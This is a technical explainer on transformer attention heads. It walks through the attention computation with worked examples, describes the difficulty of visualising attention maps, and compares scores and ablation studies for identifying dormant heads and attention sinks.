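# Visualising attention heads in transformers: active heads, dormant heads and what the displays can show

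## What an attention head computes and how much there is to display

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies most large language models. Given the beginning of a text, such a model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. Large models have thousands of them, and on any given text many add almost nothing to the result. Researchers draw pictures of attention heads to see which ones contribute on a given text and where in the text they get their information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They included such pictures in an appendix and remarked that different heads had clearly learned different tasks.

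### From text to the residual stream

Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of open models, gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English, so 1,000 tokens are roughly 650 words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Displays of attention show tokens, so they can include odd-looking fragments like these.

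The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which has several heads working in parallel, followed by a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks read from the stream and add their results back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

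Because everything enters the stream by addition, the final scores split into a sum with one term for each head, one for each feedforward block and one for the original token vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). We can therefore say that a single head adds much or little at a token. Models also rescale the stream before each block and again before the final scores, so the split is exact only if we treat that rescaling as a constant.

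### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the (rescaled) residual stream vector at position $i$. A head consists of four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose numbers come from training and stay the same for every text. The first three turn $x_i$ into three much shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The original transformer had a 512-dimensional residual stream, and each attention block had eight heads with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values.

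The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first attends to the second. The head takes their dot product (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 dimensions a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in size. The next step exponentiates the scores, which would turn a gap of 8 between two tokens into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that scores this large leave almost no gradient for training.

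The head then applies a causal mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and without the mask a head could attend to the token being predicted. Some older models have no causal mask. BERT, for example, learns to fill gaps in a text rather than continue it, so every token can attend to the whole input.

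The softmax function then turns the scores of each attending token into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

A masked score contributes $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Every other weight is positive, and each attending token's weights sum to exactly 1. This holds even when a head has nothing relevant to copy, and the weight then often goes to a sink token, which carries little relevant meaning and is usually the first token in the text.

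With these weights the head averages the value vectors, and the result is the head output:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Since it is an average, it can never be longer than the longest value vector that goes into it. Finally $W_O$, the output projection, stretches the head output back to the full width of the residual stream, and the attention block adds the results of all its heads:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{old}} + \sum_{h} z_i^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

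Vaswani and colleagues described this last step differently. They joined the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplied them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block and adding the products gives the same result. Heads in the same layer are therefore independent, and one can study or remove any of them on its own.

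Only the mask in these formulas depends on the order of the tokens, so models supply position information separately. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each token vector at the start. Llama 3 uses rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score also depends on the distance between tokens. Position information lets a head attend to the previous token, whatever that token is.

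### Three tokens worked through

Take the tokens "the", "cat" and "sat", and a toy head with two-dimensional vectors. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| sat | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The dot products of the query for "sat" with the three keys are 1, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives scores of 0.71, 2.83 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 2.03, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 23.06. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights 0.088, 0.734 and 0.178, so "sat" attends mostly to "cat".

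For "cat" the three dot products are 1, 2 and 1, but the mask removes the last one because it belongs to "sat", which comes later. The two remaining weights are 0.330 and 0.670. Without the mask they would have been 0.248 and 0.503, with another 0.248 on "sat". The mask acts before the softmax, so the remaining weights increase and still sum to 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever its query.

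Arranged in a table, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to, these weights are the head's attention map:

| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.330 | 0.670 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.088 | 0.734 | 0.178 |

The head output at "sat" is 0.088 × (1, 0) + 0.734 × (0, 2) + 0.178 × (1, 1), or about (0.27, 1.65). Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and $W_O$ has the rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). The projected output is then (0.27, 1.65, 1.38). If the stream at "sat" held (1, 0, 2) before and this is the only head in its layer, the stream now holds (1.27, 1.65, 3.38).

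### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices work in pairs. Leaving position aside, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the result only through their product, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to and in what form it writes the copy into the residual stream.

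The split name from earlier shows how the two circuits work together. Elhage and colleagues trained very small models, with a single layer and no feedforward blocks, and found heads that partly specialised in words that split into several tokens when no space precedes them. When the current token is "R", the QK circuit of such a head gives a high score to an earlier " Ralph". The OV circuit then uses " Ralph" to raise the probability of "alph" as the next token.

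They also found that the split directly causes errors, which are very common in their one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output depends only on the attended token, "keep", and not on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

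Every head uses both circuits at once, but Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating them separately. Suppose we run a model that has only attention layers, record all its attention weights, then run it again with the weights frozen at those values. The second run is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it far easier to analyse than the original. Full-size models also have feedforward blocks, which are not linear, so in those models the simplification holds only for the attention part.

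### How many weights there are

A single map of three tokens fits in a small table, but a model produces one such map for every head in every layer. Together, the maps for one input make up the attention space, an array $A[l, h, i, j]$ indexed by layer, head, attending token and attended token. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used library for running open models, a program that requests attention weights gets them in nearly this form, as one array per layer indexed by input text, head, attending token and attended token.

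The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Under the causal mask, the first token of a text has one weight per head, the second has two, and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has 500,500 weights per head and about 512 million across the model. The larger Llama 3 models have more layers and more heads per layer, and Meta trained the family on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens.

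| Llama 3 model | Layers × heads | Heads in total | Weights on 100 tokens | Weights on 1,000 tokens | Weights on 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 5.2 million | 512 million | 8.8 trillion |
| 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 26 million | 2.6 billion | 44 trillion |
| 405B | 126 × 128 | 16,128 | 81 million | 8.1 billion | 139 trillion |

These models save memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values (four heads per set in the 8B model, sixteen in the 405B). Sharing does not reduce the number of maps, because each head still has its own queries.

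The length of the text has the largest effect on the number of weights, since ten times as many tokens means about a hundred times as many weights. A 4K monitor has about 8.3 million pixels, so at one pixel per weight, the 512 million weights of the 8B model on 650 words of text would fill about 60 screens. Fitting all 1,024 maps on one monitor in a 32-by-32 grid would leave a square about 67 pixels on a side for each map, and each pixel would have to represent about 220 cells.

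Any display must therefore either fix some of the array's indices or summarise over some of them. Choosing a layer and a head leaves one map, and choosing an attending token as well leaves one row of that map. Summarising can mean shrinking the maps, averaging them or reducing each to a single number. Both approaches lose information, and averaging can also mislead. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and another puts all its weight on the first token, their average shows the weight split evenly between the two tokens, a pattern neither head has.

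Memory limits force the same choice before anything is displayed. Fast implementations of attention avoid holding a whole map in memory. FlashAttention-2, as *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) describes it, processes the queries and keys in small blocks and computes the exact head outputs without writing out the full table of scores. It computes the weights only temporarily and does not return them, so a tool that displays them has to use slower code. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a method for tracing which parts of an image a model uses while it reasons in text, runs the slower code only for the layers that link text to image. It also merges the weights over each completed reasoning step, because keeping them for every token in a trace of 2,000 tokens or more can take a lot of memory.

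Some recent models have fewer attention maps to display than their number of layers suggests. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reviewed 59 documented releases from 14 model families and found that a growing number combine different mechanisms across their layers. One of these, linear attention, folds all earlier text into a state of fixed size, so the layer can't directly retrieve individual past tokens and computes no softmax weights over them that a tool could draw. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examines two hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use linear attention and only 6 have ordinary attention maps. Falcon-H1-0.5B has an attention path in all 36 of its blocks, but a second mechanism runs beside it in each, so the maps cover only one of the two routes by which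 information reaches a later token. Tan and colleagues also found that explicit retrieval of individual tokens persists in high-performing open models, so attention maps are not about to disappear.

Even the complete attention space holds only the weights, which are one of several quantities that a head computes. The QK circuit produces the map and the OV circuit does not affect it, so two heads with identical maps can write entirely different things into the residual stream, and a large weight on a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. In the 8B model, where each head works with 128 dimensions, the head outputs for the same 1,000 tokens add 131 million numbers that no map shows. Early tools did not show what happens after the weights are computed. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a display that follows the calculation from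 query and key through the dot product to the softmax, and leaves the value vectors for future work. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures attention weights, value vectors and head outputs separately, because a head can appear active by one of these measures and inactive by another.

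## What "active" and "dormant" mean and how they are measured

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. The same head can therefore be active at one token and dormant at the next. They describe a dormant head as typically giving most of its attention weight to the first token. That token's value vector is very short, so the head's output is short too and the model's predictions barely depend on it.

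Based on that description, researchers can measure dormancy by the attention weights, the length (norm) of the value vectors, the norm of the head output, or the effect of removing the head. The number of dormant heads depends heavily on the measure and the cut-off. *Deja Vu* (2023), a method for speeding up language models, keeps only the heads with large output norms and can silence over 80% of heads at a given token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found about 12% of heads dormant, using other models and a different test.

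### Six scores

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) wrote down six scores, each of which reduces a head's behaviour on one text to a single number. They call the heads that a score picks out "inactive", which here means dormant. In the notation of the previous section, with $N$ tokens in the text, attention weights $a_{ij}$, value vectors $v_j$ and head outputs $z_i$, the scores are:

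| Score | Formula | The head is dormant if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of the first token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i1}$ | above a threshold |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$ | below a threshold |
| First value vector norm | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | below a threshold |
| Average value vector norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_i\rVert$ | below a threshold |
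| Last head output norm | $\lVert z_N\rVert$ | below a threshold |
| Average head output norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i\rVert$ | below a threshold |

The first-token score is the easiest to read off an attention map, where a high score shows up as a bright first column. But it covers only one position, and models differ in which tokens they use as sinks. Qwen2.5-7B mostly uses the second token, while Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B split the attention between two sink tokens. A head in one of these models can put nearly all its attention on sink tokens and still get a modest first-token score.

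The score also depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, which averages 0.29 over 10 tokens and 0.014 over 500. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a threshold of 0.077 for one OLMo 2 model, so this head would count as dormant on any text of up to 60 tokens. When they fed three texts to the model at increasing lengths, the share of heads that counted as dormant by the first-token score kept falling.

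Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 if every token puts all its weight on a single token, and highest if the head spreads the weight evenly. A head that attends to a sink therefore has low entropy wherever the sink is, but so does a head that always attends to the previous token, which may be useful. A head's place in an entropy ranking can also change. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into types by attention entropy and found that the sorting changed with the context.

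The two value-vector scores have the opposite limitation, since they ignore where the attention goes. Only the head output combines the attention weights with the value vectors. The head output at the last position has its own score because the model predicts the next token from that position.

Norms have no natural unit, and a norm of 0.3 could be small in one layer and large in another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore added a normalised version of each score, which divides the score $s_h$ of head $h$ by the average over all $H$ heads in the same layer:

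$$\tilde{s}_h = \frac{s_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} s_{h'}}$$

That makes twelve scores in all. With a threshold of 0.1 on the normalised average head output norm, a head is dormant if the average length of its outputs is less than a tenth of what is typical for its layer. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the same ratio to individual units in feedforward blocks, but warns that a low value there does not mean the unit is completely inactive.

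The normalised scores in a layer average 1, so at least one head must score 1 or more. A threshold below 1 therefore labels at least one head active, even if every head's output is close to zero. *Polar Sparsity* (2025), another method for faster inference, counts the *k* heads with the highest output norms on each input as active, so the number of active heads is always the same.

None of the twelve scores compares a head's output with the residual stream it is added to. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, point out that a block's output tends to shrink relative to the stream with depth. A head in a late layer could therefore have a normal score for its layer and still change the stream very little.

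### Three heads compared

An invented example illustrates the differences. Heads A and B have the same attention map for a text of 100 tokens. Every token after the first gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token and 0.05 to itself. The first token's value vector has norm 0.05 in head A and norm 2 in head B, and all other value vectors in both heads have norm 1. In head C, each token splits its attention equally between itself and the three tokens before it (or as many as there are), and every value vector has norm 0.05.

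| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of the first token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| First value vector norm | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Average value vector norm | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Last head output norm | at most 0.10 | at least 1.85 | at most 0.05 |
| Average head output norm | at most 0.10 | at least 1.85 | at most 0.05 |

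No score that uses only the attention weights can distinguish head A from head B, even though B's output vectors are at least 18 times as long. Of the two, only A can be dormant in the sense of Guo and colleagues. Head C would look active on an attention map, with a band of weight along the diagonal, but it adds almost nothing.

The average value vector norm does not identify head A as dormant, because only one of its hundred value vectors is short, even though that one gets 95% of the attention. The first value vector norm classifies all three heads correctly, but it would misclassify a head that has a short first value vector and attends to other tokens. The output norms are correct for all three heads, as expected, because they measure roughly what the definition describes.

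Head B is still an unusual active head because it writes nearly the same vector at every token, 0.95 times the first value vector plus a small remainder. The causal mask prevents the first value vector from carrying any information about the rest of the text. We can't tell from any norm whether B matters to the model.

### Removing a head

The direct way to find out is ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a head's output to zero and measures the loss of accuracy on a task. For a model $M$, a head $h$ and a task $T$, the importance of the head is

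$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

where $M \setminus \{h\}$ is the model without the head. By this standard a head is unimportant for a task if removing it leaves accuracy about the same, whatever its attention map looks like.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces a head's output with its mean instead of zero, a method called mean ablation. In one set of tests, the mean is the average at the last token over 29 tasks. The choice of replacement determines the result for head B. Zeroing removes a vector of norm 1.85 or more at every token, and later layers may rely on that vector. Mean ablation changes almost nothing, because the head's output hardly varies. Zeroing therefore tests whether the model depends on the vector at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the vector varies with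 the input.

To compare first-token scores with the effects of ablation, Sok and colleagues zeroed the heads of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Removing the heads with the highest first-token scores consistently left accuracy near the baseline. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects, and some removals lowered accuracy. The relationship was less clear in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where first-token scores were high but removing a head occasionally lowered accuracy.

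*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found seemingly the opposite. In the Pythia models, especially early in training, many of the heads with the largest causal effect had the first-token pattern. But its ablation compares a model from before an ability appeared with the same model from after, so it measures how much a head's change during training mattered, rather than how much the head contributes to the finished model. For ordinary use, I would put more weight on the single-head results, though a map with a bright first column is still only a hint that the head is dormant.

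### Zeroing many heads at once

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used zeroing to compare their twelve scores. They tested 14 models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, including both base and instruction-tuned versions. The main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, with four answer choices each. The prompts included five worked examples and were typically about 3,000 tokens long.

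A model answers such a question in a single forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. In each layer, the modified model computes a score for each head and sets the outputs of heads on the dormant side of the threshold to zero before moving to the next layer. It repeats this selection for each question. The researchers tested each score at seven thresholds, which gave a curve of accuracy against the share of heads removed. From these curves they took the largest share that kept accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

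On average over the 14 models that share was 12.18%, against 4.61% with the first-token score. In a model with 1,024 heads, this would be about 125 heads against 47. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the 12.18% takes the best of the other scores for each model separately, and a contest between one score and the winner of a large group favours the group. For three of the models they also give results for the normalised average head output norm alone, which was the best score overall:

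| Model | First-token score | Normalised average head output norm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.67% | 7.29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Average | 2.64% | 8.60% |

So a single rule still finds about three times as many removable heads as the first-token score, at least on these three models.

Two other multiple-choice tests gave higher figures. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the average was 21.38%, compared with 10.01% for the first-token score. On WinoGrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, it was 14.45%, compared with 6.90%. The first-token score beat all the others on three models in PIQA and two in WinoGrande, but it was erratic. On PIQA, it allowed the removal of 31.30% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but none in the base version.

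These scores measure the head output $z_i$ before the output projection, whereas Guo and colleagues measure the contribution after it, since that is what enters the residual stream. The projection can stretch some outputs more than others. With the toy matrix $W_O$ from the previous section, the head outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have norm 1.41, but the projected vectors have norms of 1.41 and 2.45. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues preferred to measure before the projection because $W_O$ mixes the outputs of all heads into a shared space, where two contributions can cancel. When they measured after it instead, the average in the table above changed from 8.60% to 8.29%, and individual models moved by one or two percentage points, some up and some down.

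The scores also pick different heads. The researchers measured the overlap as intersection over union, the number of heads that both scores select divided by the number that at least one selects. The highest value was 0.58, which means that two scores selecting 100 heads each would have only about 73 in common. Two displays of the same model on the same text, one colouring heads by first-token weight and the other by output norm, could therefore show quite different sets of dormant heads even if both work correctly.

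A threshold is more useful if it works on different kinds of text, but thresholds on the first-token score transfer poorly. On a collection of educational web pages, a small fraction of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, and on MMLU almost none did. The researchers suggest text length as one explanation, since the web texts had between 30 and 3,000 tokens and many were much shorter than the MMLU prompts. The same thresholds on the normalised output norm worked across models and datasets, while the first-token score needed new ones for each combination.

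### How much weight the 12% can bear

All three tests are multiple-choice, which exercises only part of what a language model does. A head that helps to keep a long answer coherent could be irrelevant to choosing between A and B. The first version of the study also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution. With the normalised output norm, three base models stayed within 1% of their original accuracy after losing 26.8% (Llama-3.1-8B), 19.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 16.0% (OLMo 2 7B) of their heads. That is encouraging, but the revised version leaves text generation to future work and warns that zeroing a single wrong head can ruin everything the model writes afterwards.

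Sok and colleagues give a reason to take the warning seriously. They permanently removed the 12.5% of heads in Qwen3-4B with the highest first-token scores. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.643, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.861 to 0.317. Gemma-3-12B held up much better, falling from 0.715 to 0.667. These results don't refute the GSM8K figures above, because Sok and colleagues used the weaker score and a fixed set of heads, but they do show that a multiple-choice average can hide serious damage.

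The share of heads counted as dormant also depends on how much accuracy loss is tolerated. One percentage point on MMLU is about 140 questions, and even more answers can change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. In the first version of the study, which averaged accuracy over four multiple-choice tests, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 19.6% of its heads within the 1% tolerance, 17.0% within half a percent, and none if accuracy had to stay at the baseline. Across the six base models in that version, the average share was 18.7% with the 1% tolerance and 8.1% with no loss allowed. Many of the heads these tests count as dormant therefore seem to have some small effect.

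Zeroing a very short vector is almost by definition a small change, so this test favours scores that select heads with short outputs. The result is still informative, because the model could have depended on small vectors and mostly didn't. But zeroing leaves out heads like B, which write a large and nearly constant vector. The study did not try mean ablation, which might show that the model can do without the variation in these heads' outputs too. The share of heads that carry no information about the text would then be larger than 12%.

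Finally, the method assigns one label to a head for a whole text, while Guo and colleagues define dormancy at each token. Suppose a head writes a vector of norm 10 at five of 3,000 tokens and a vector of norm 0.01 at the rest. Its average output norm is about 0.03, so it would probably count as dormant, although it is very active at those five tokens. A display that marks whole heads as active or dormant hides such cases.

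### Dormant, rarely used, redundant and prunable

A head that is dormant on one kind of text can be important on another. Guo and colleagues give the example of head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero) of Llama 2 7B. On samples from Wikipedia, the head attends to the first token, and zeroing it has hardly any effect on the model's loss, its average prediction error. On code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing it makes the predictions much worse. Testing the head only on Wikipedia would therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need it.

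The number of dormant heads also varies with the text. In the first version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 excerpts of 500 tokens each from educational web pages. More heads tended to be dormant on prose and conversation than on code, mathematics, citations and lists. The density of alphabetic characters alone explained 29.5% of the variance between excerpts, and adding a classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to be English raised this to 35.8%. The researchers suggest that fluent English might engage more heads because models train on so much of it, but in their own data, texts that scored higher as English had more dormant heads.

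A head can also be rarely needed because it serves a narrow purpose. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls a head task-specific if removing it substantially reduces performance on one task and barely affects unrelated ones. Such a head may look expendable on a broad benchmark because only a small share of the questions need it.

A redundant head may write a long vector into the residual stream, but removing it has little effect because other heads supply much the same information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In each model, it replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their means and measured how much of the model's advantage on repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged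 from 3.6% in GPT-2-large to 63.7% in another model. The paper selected these heads because they clearly attend to the right place on the same text, so ablation alone would be a poor test of whether a head is dormant.

A permanently pruned head has to be dispensable on every text the model will ever process, whereas the 12% in the zeroing study are different heads for each question. Sok and colleagues deleted a fixed set of heads, leaving the first and last layers intact, and at moderate levels this worked fairly well on multiple-choice tests. After Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its heads, its average score dropped from 0.673 to 0.631. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

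Choosing heads separately for each input avoids the problem of a fixed set but saves little computation, because the best score requires each head's output, so a program must compute a head before it can decide whether to skip it. *Polar Sparsity* instead trains a small network to predict which heads will have the largest outputs, and computes only those.

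## Why heads fall dormant

Because each token's attention weights must sum to 1, a head can't give every token zero weight, even when none of them is useful. Spreading the weight evenly doesn't reduce the output to zero. The average of $n$ independent random vectors of norm 1 has a norm of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for a hundred tokens but 0.5 for four. The norm is larger if the vectors share a direction.

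A head can solve the problem by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, as head A did in the previous section. Researchers still disagree about whether softmax models need this arrangement or just happen to develop it during training, and about whether the sink token has other uses.

### Short value vectors and long residual vectors

Guo and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and looked at the start marker, a special token that comes before the text. Many heads in layer 24 gave it a large share of their attention. The start marker's value vectors were much shorter than those of the other tokens, on average over all layers and heads, but its residual stream vector was much longer from layer 1 to layer 30 (counting from zero).

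A long residual vector can produce a short value vector because the model rescales the residual stream before each attention block, so mainly the vector's direction matters. $W_V$ can map that direction to almost zero, while $W_K$ maps it to a key that matches most queries. For example, Guo and colleagues found that in head 31 of layer 0 in Llama-3.1-8B, the queries of all tokens were nearly orthogonal to every key except the start marker's, so the start marker got the attention weight.

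*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's value vectors are close to zero in several models with ordinary softmax attention. Setting them to exactly zero hardly changed performance. These models therefore make little use of what the heads copy from the first token, even though it receives a lot of attention.

The causal mask helps to explain why the sink is usually the first token, since that is the only token that every other token can attend to. The sink can be an ordinary word. In OLMo, an open model with no special start marker, the first word of the text becomes a sink. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of their test sentence, the new first word still became a sink in many heads of layer 24, and the first full stop shared the attention with it.

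Full stops also serve as sinks in Llama 2 but not in Llama 3.1, at least on prose. Guo and colleagues suggest that the amount of code in the training data could explain the difference, because punctuation carries more meaning in code. Llama 3.1 trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code and Llama 2 on at most 0.16 trillion. The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

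### The Bigram-Backcopy task

To study how sinks form, Guo and colleagues trained very small transformers on an artificial task with a vocabulary of 64 characters. Each text begins with a start marker. After 61 of the characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are taken from the works of Shakespeare. The other three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so a text that ends in "he" continues with another "h".

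The feedforward block can handle the random rule, which depends only on the current character. The copying rule depends on the previous character, which the model can get only through attention. After 10,000 training steps, a model with one layer and one head predicted the texts almost as well as possible. Its attention map shows that the head attends to the previous character at triggers and to the start marker at nearly all other characters. The start marker has the shortest value vector in the text.

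Zeroing one component at a time confirmed the division of labour:

| Component set to zero | Predictions after ordinary characters | Predictions after triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Unaffected | Worse than random guessing |
| Feedforward block | Close to random guessing | Still much better than random guessing |

The head is thus active at triggers and dormant elsewhere in the same text. Its value vectors stay long because the model needs them at every trigger, but at ordinary characters the model has to avoid copying them.

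Sinks kept growing long after the model had learned the task. Both kinds of prediction were close to optimal after about 1,000 steps, but the scores on the start marker kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking.

### How the sink and the short value vector reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues explain this continued growth with a simplified version of the model. They assume that the feedforward block already predicts ordinary characters perfectly and that the head already handles triggers. Two things can still change: the score (or logit) $\alpha$ that an ordinary character gives to the start marker, and the start marker's value vector $\beta$. All other scores at ordinary characters are zero. If $M$ characters follow the start marker, the softmax gives the start marker a weight of $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+M)$ and each of the others a weight of $1/(e^\alpha+M)$. The model's output scores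 after an ordinary character $v$ are then

$$\log p_v \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,u_k$$

Here $p_v$ is the list of correct probabilities, and $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ has appeared. The value vector of $k$ is $\xi_k u_k$, which raises the score of $k$ by $\xi_k$.

The first term is already correct, so the last one can only do harm. It makes characters more likely just because they appeared earlier in the text. Training can't remove the value vectors because the head needs them at triggers, but it can reduce their weight by raising $\alpha$.

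Suppose $\beta$ has the same value in every entry. It then raises all output scores equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For large $\alpha$, the remaining error in the scores is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. The loss grows with the square of the error, so both the excess loss and its slope are proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. Training follows the slope:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx C e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + r(t)$$

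where $C$ is a constant, $t$ is training time and $r(t)$ stays within fixed bounds. If we ignore $r(t)$, a hundred times as much training multiplies $e^\alpha$ by ten. In a text of 100 tokens where the start marker has a weight of 0.5, its weight would rise to 0.91 after a hundred times as long and to 0.99 after another factor of a hundred. The growth slows down but never stops.

In the other half of the argument, Guo and colleagues fix $\alpha$ at a large value and show that training removes nearly everything from the value vector $\beta$ except the part that is equal in all entries. If $\beta$ starts out random, this part has roughly $1/\sqrt{64}$, or one eighth, of the original norm.

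The two processes reinforce each other. A short value vector makes the start marker a harmless place to put attention, so training moves more weight there. With more weight on the marker, anything harmful left in its value vector does more damage, so training removes it. The process settles when all ordinary characters give the start marker nearly the same large score.

However, the mathematics covers each half only with the other held fixed, and it does not establish whether a large sink has to form. For any $\alpha$, even a small one, some $\beta$ cancels the remaining error completely. In practice, the models ended up with a large $\alpha$. The measured score grew roughly as the logarithm of time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It then sped up before levelling off around step 100,000, which the formula does not predict.

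### Replacing the softmax, and the long residual vector

If the sum-to-1 rule drives this process, removing the rule should stop it. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to 1, so a head can give zero weight to every token. When Guo and colleagues trained the one-layer model with ReLU attention, it reached the best possible loss on both kinds of prediction after 200 steps. The start marker's score did not rise, and its value vector did not shrink.

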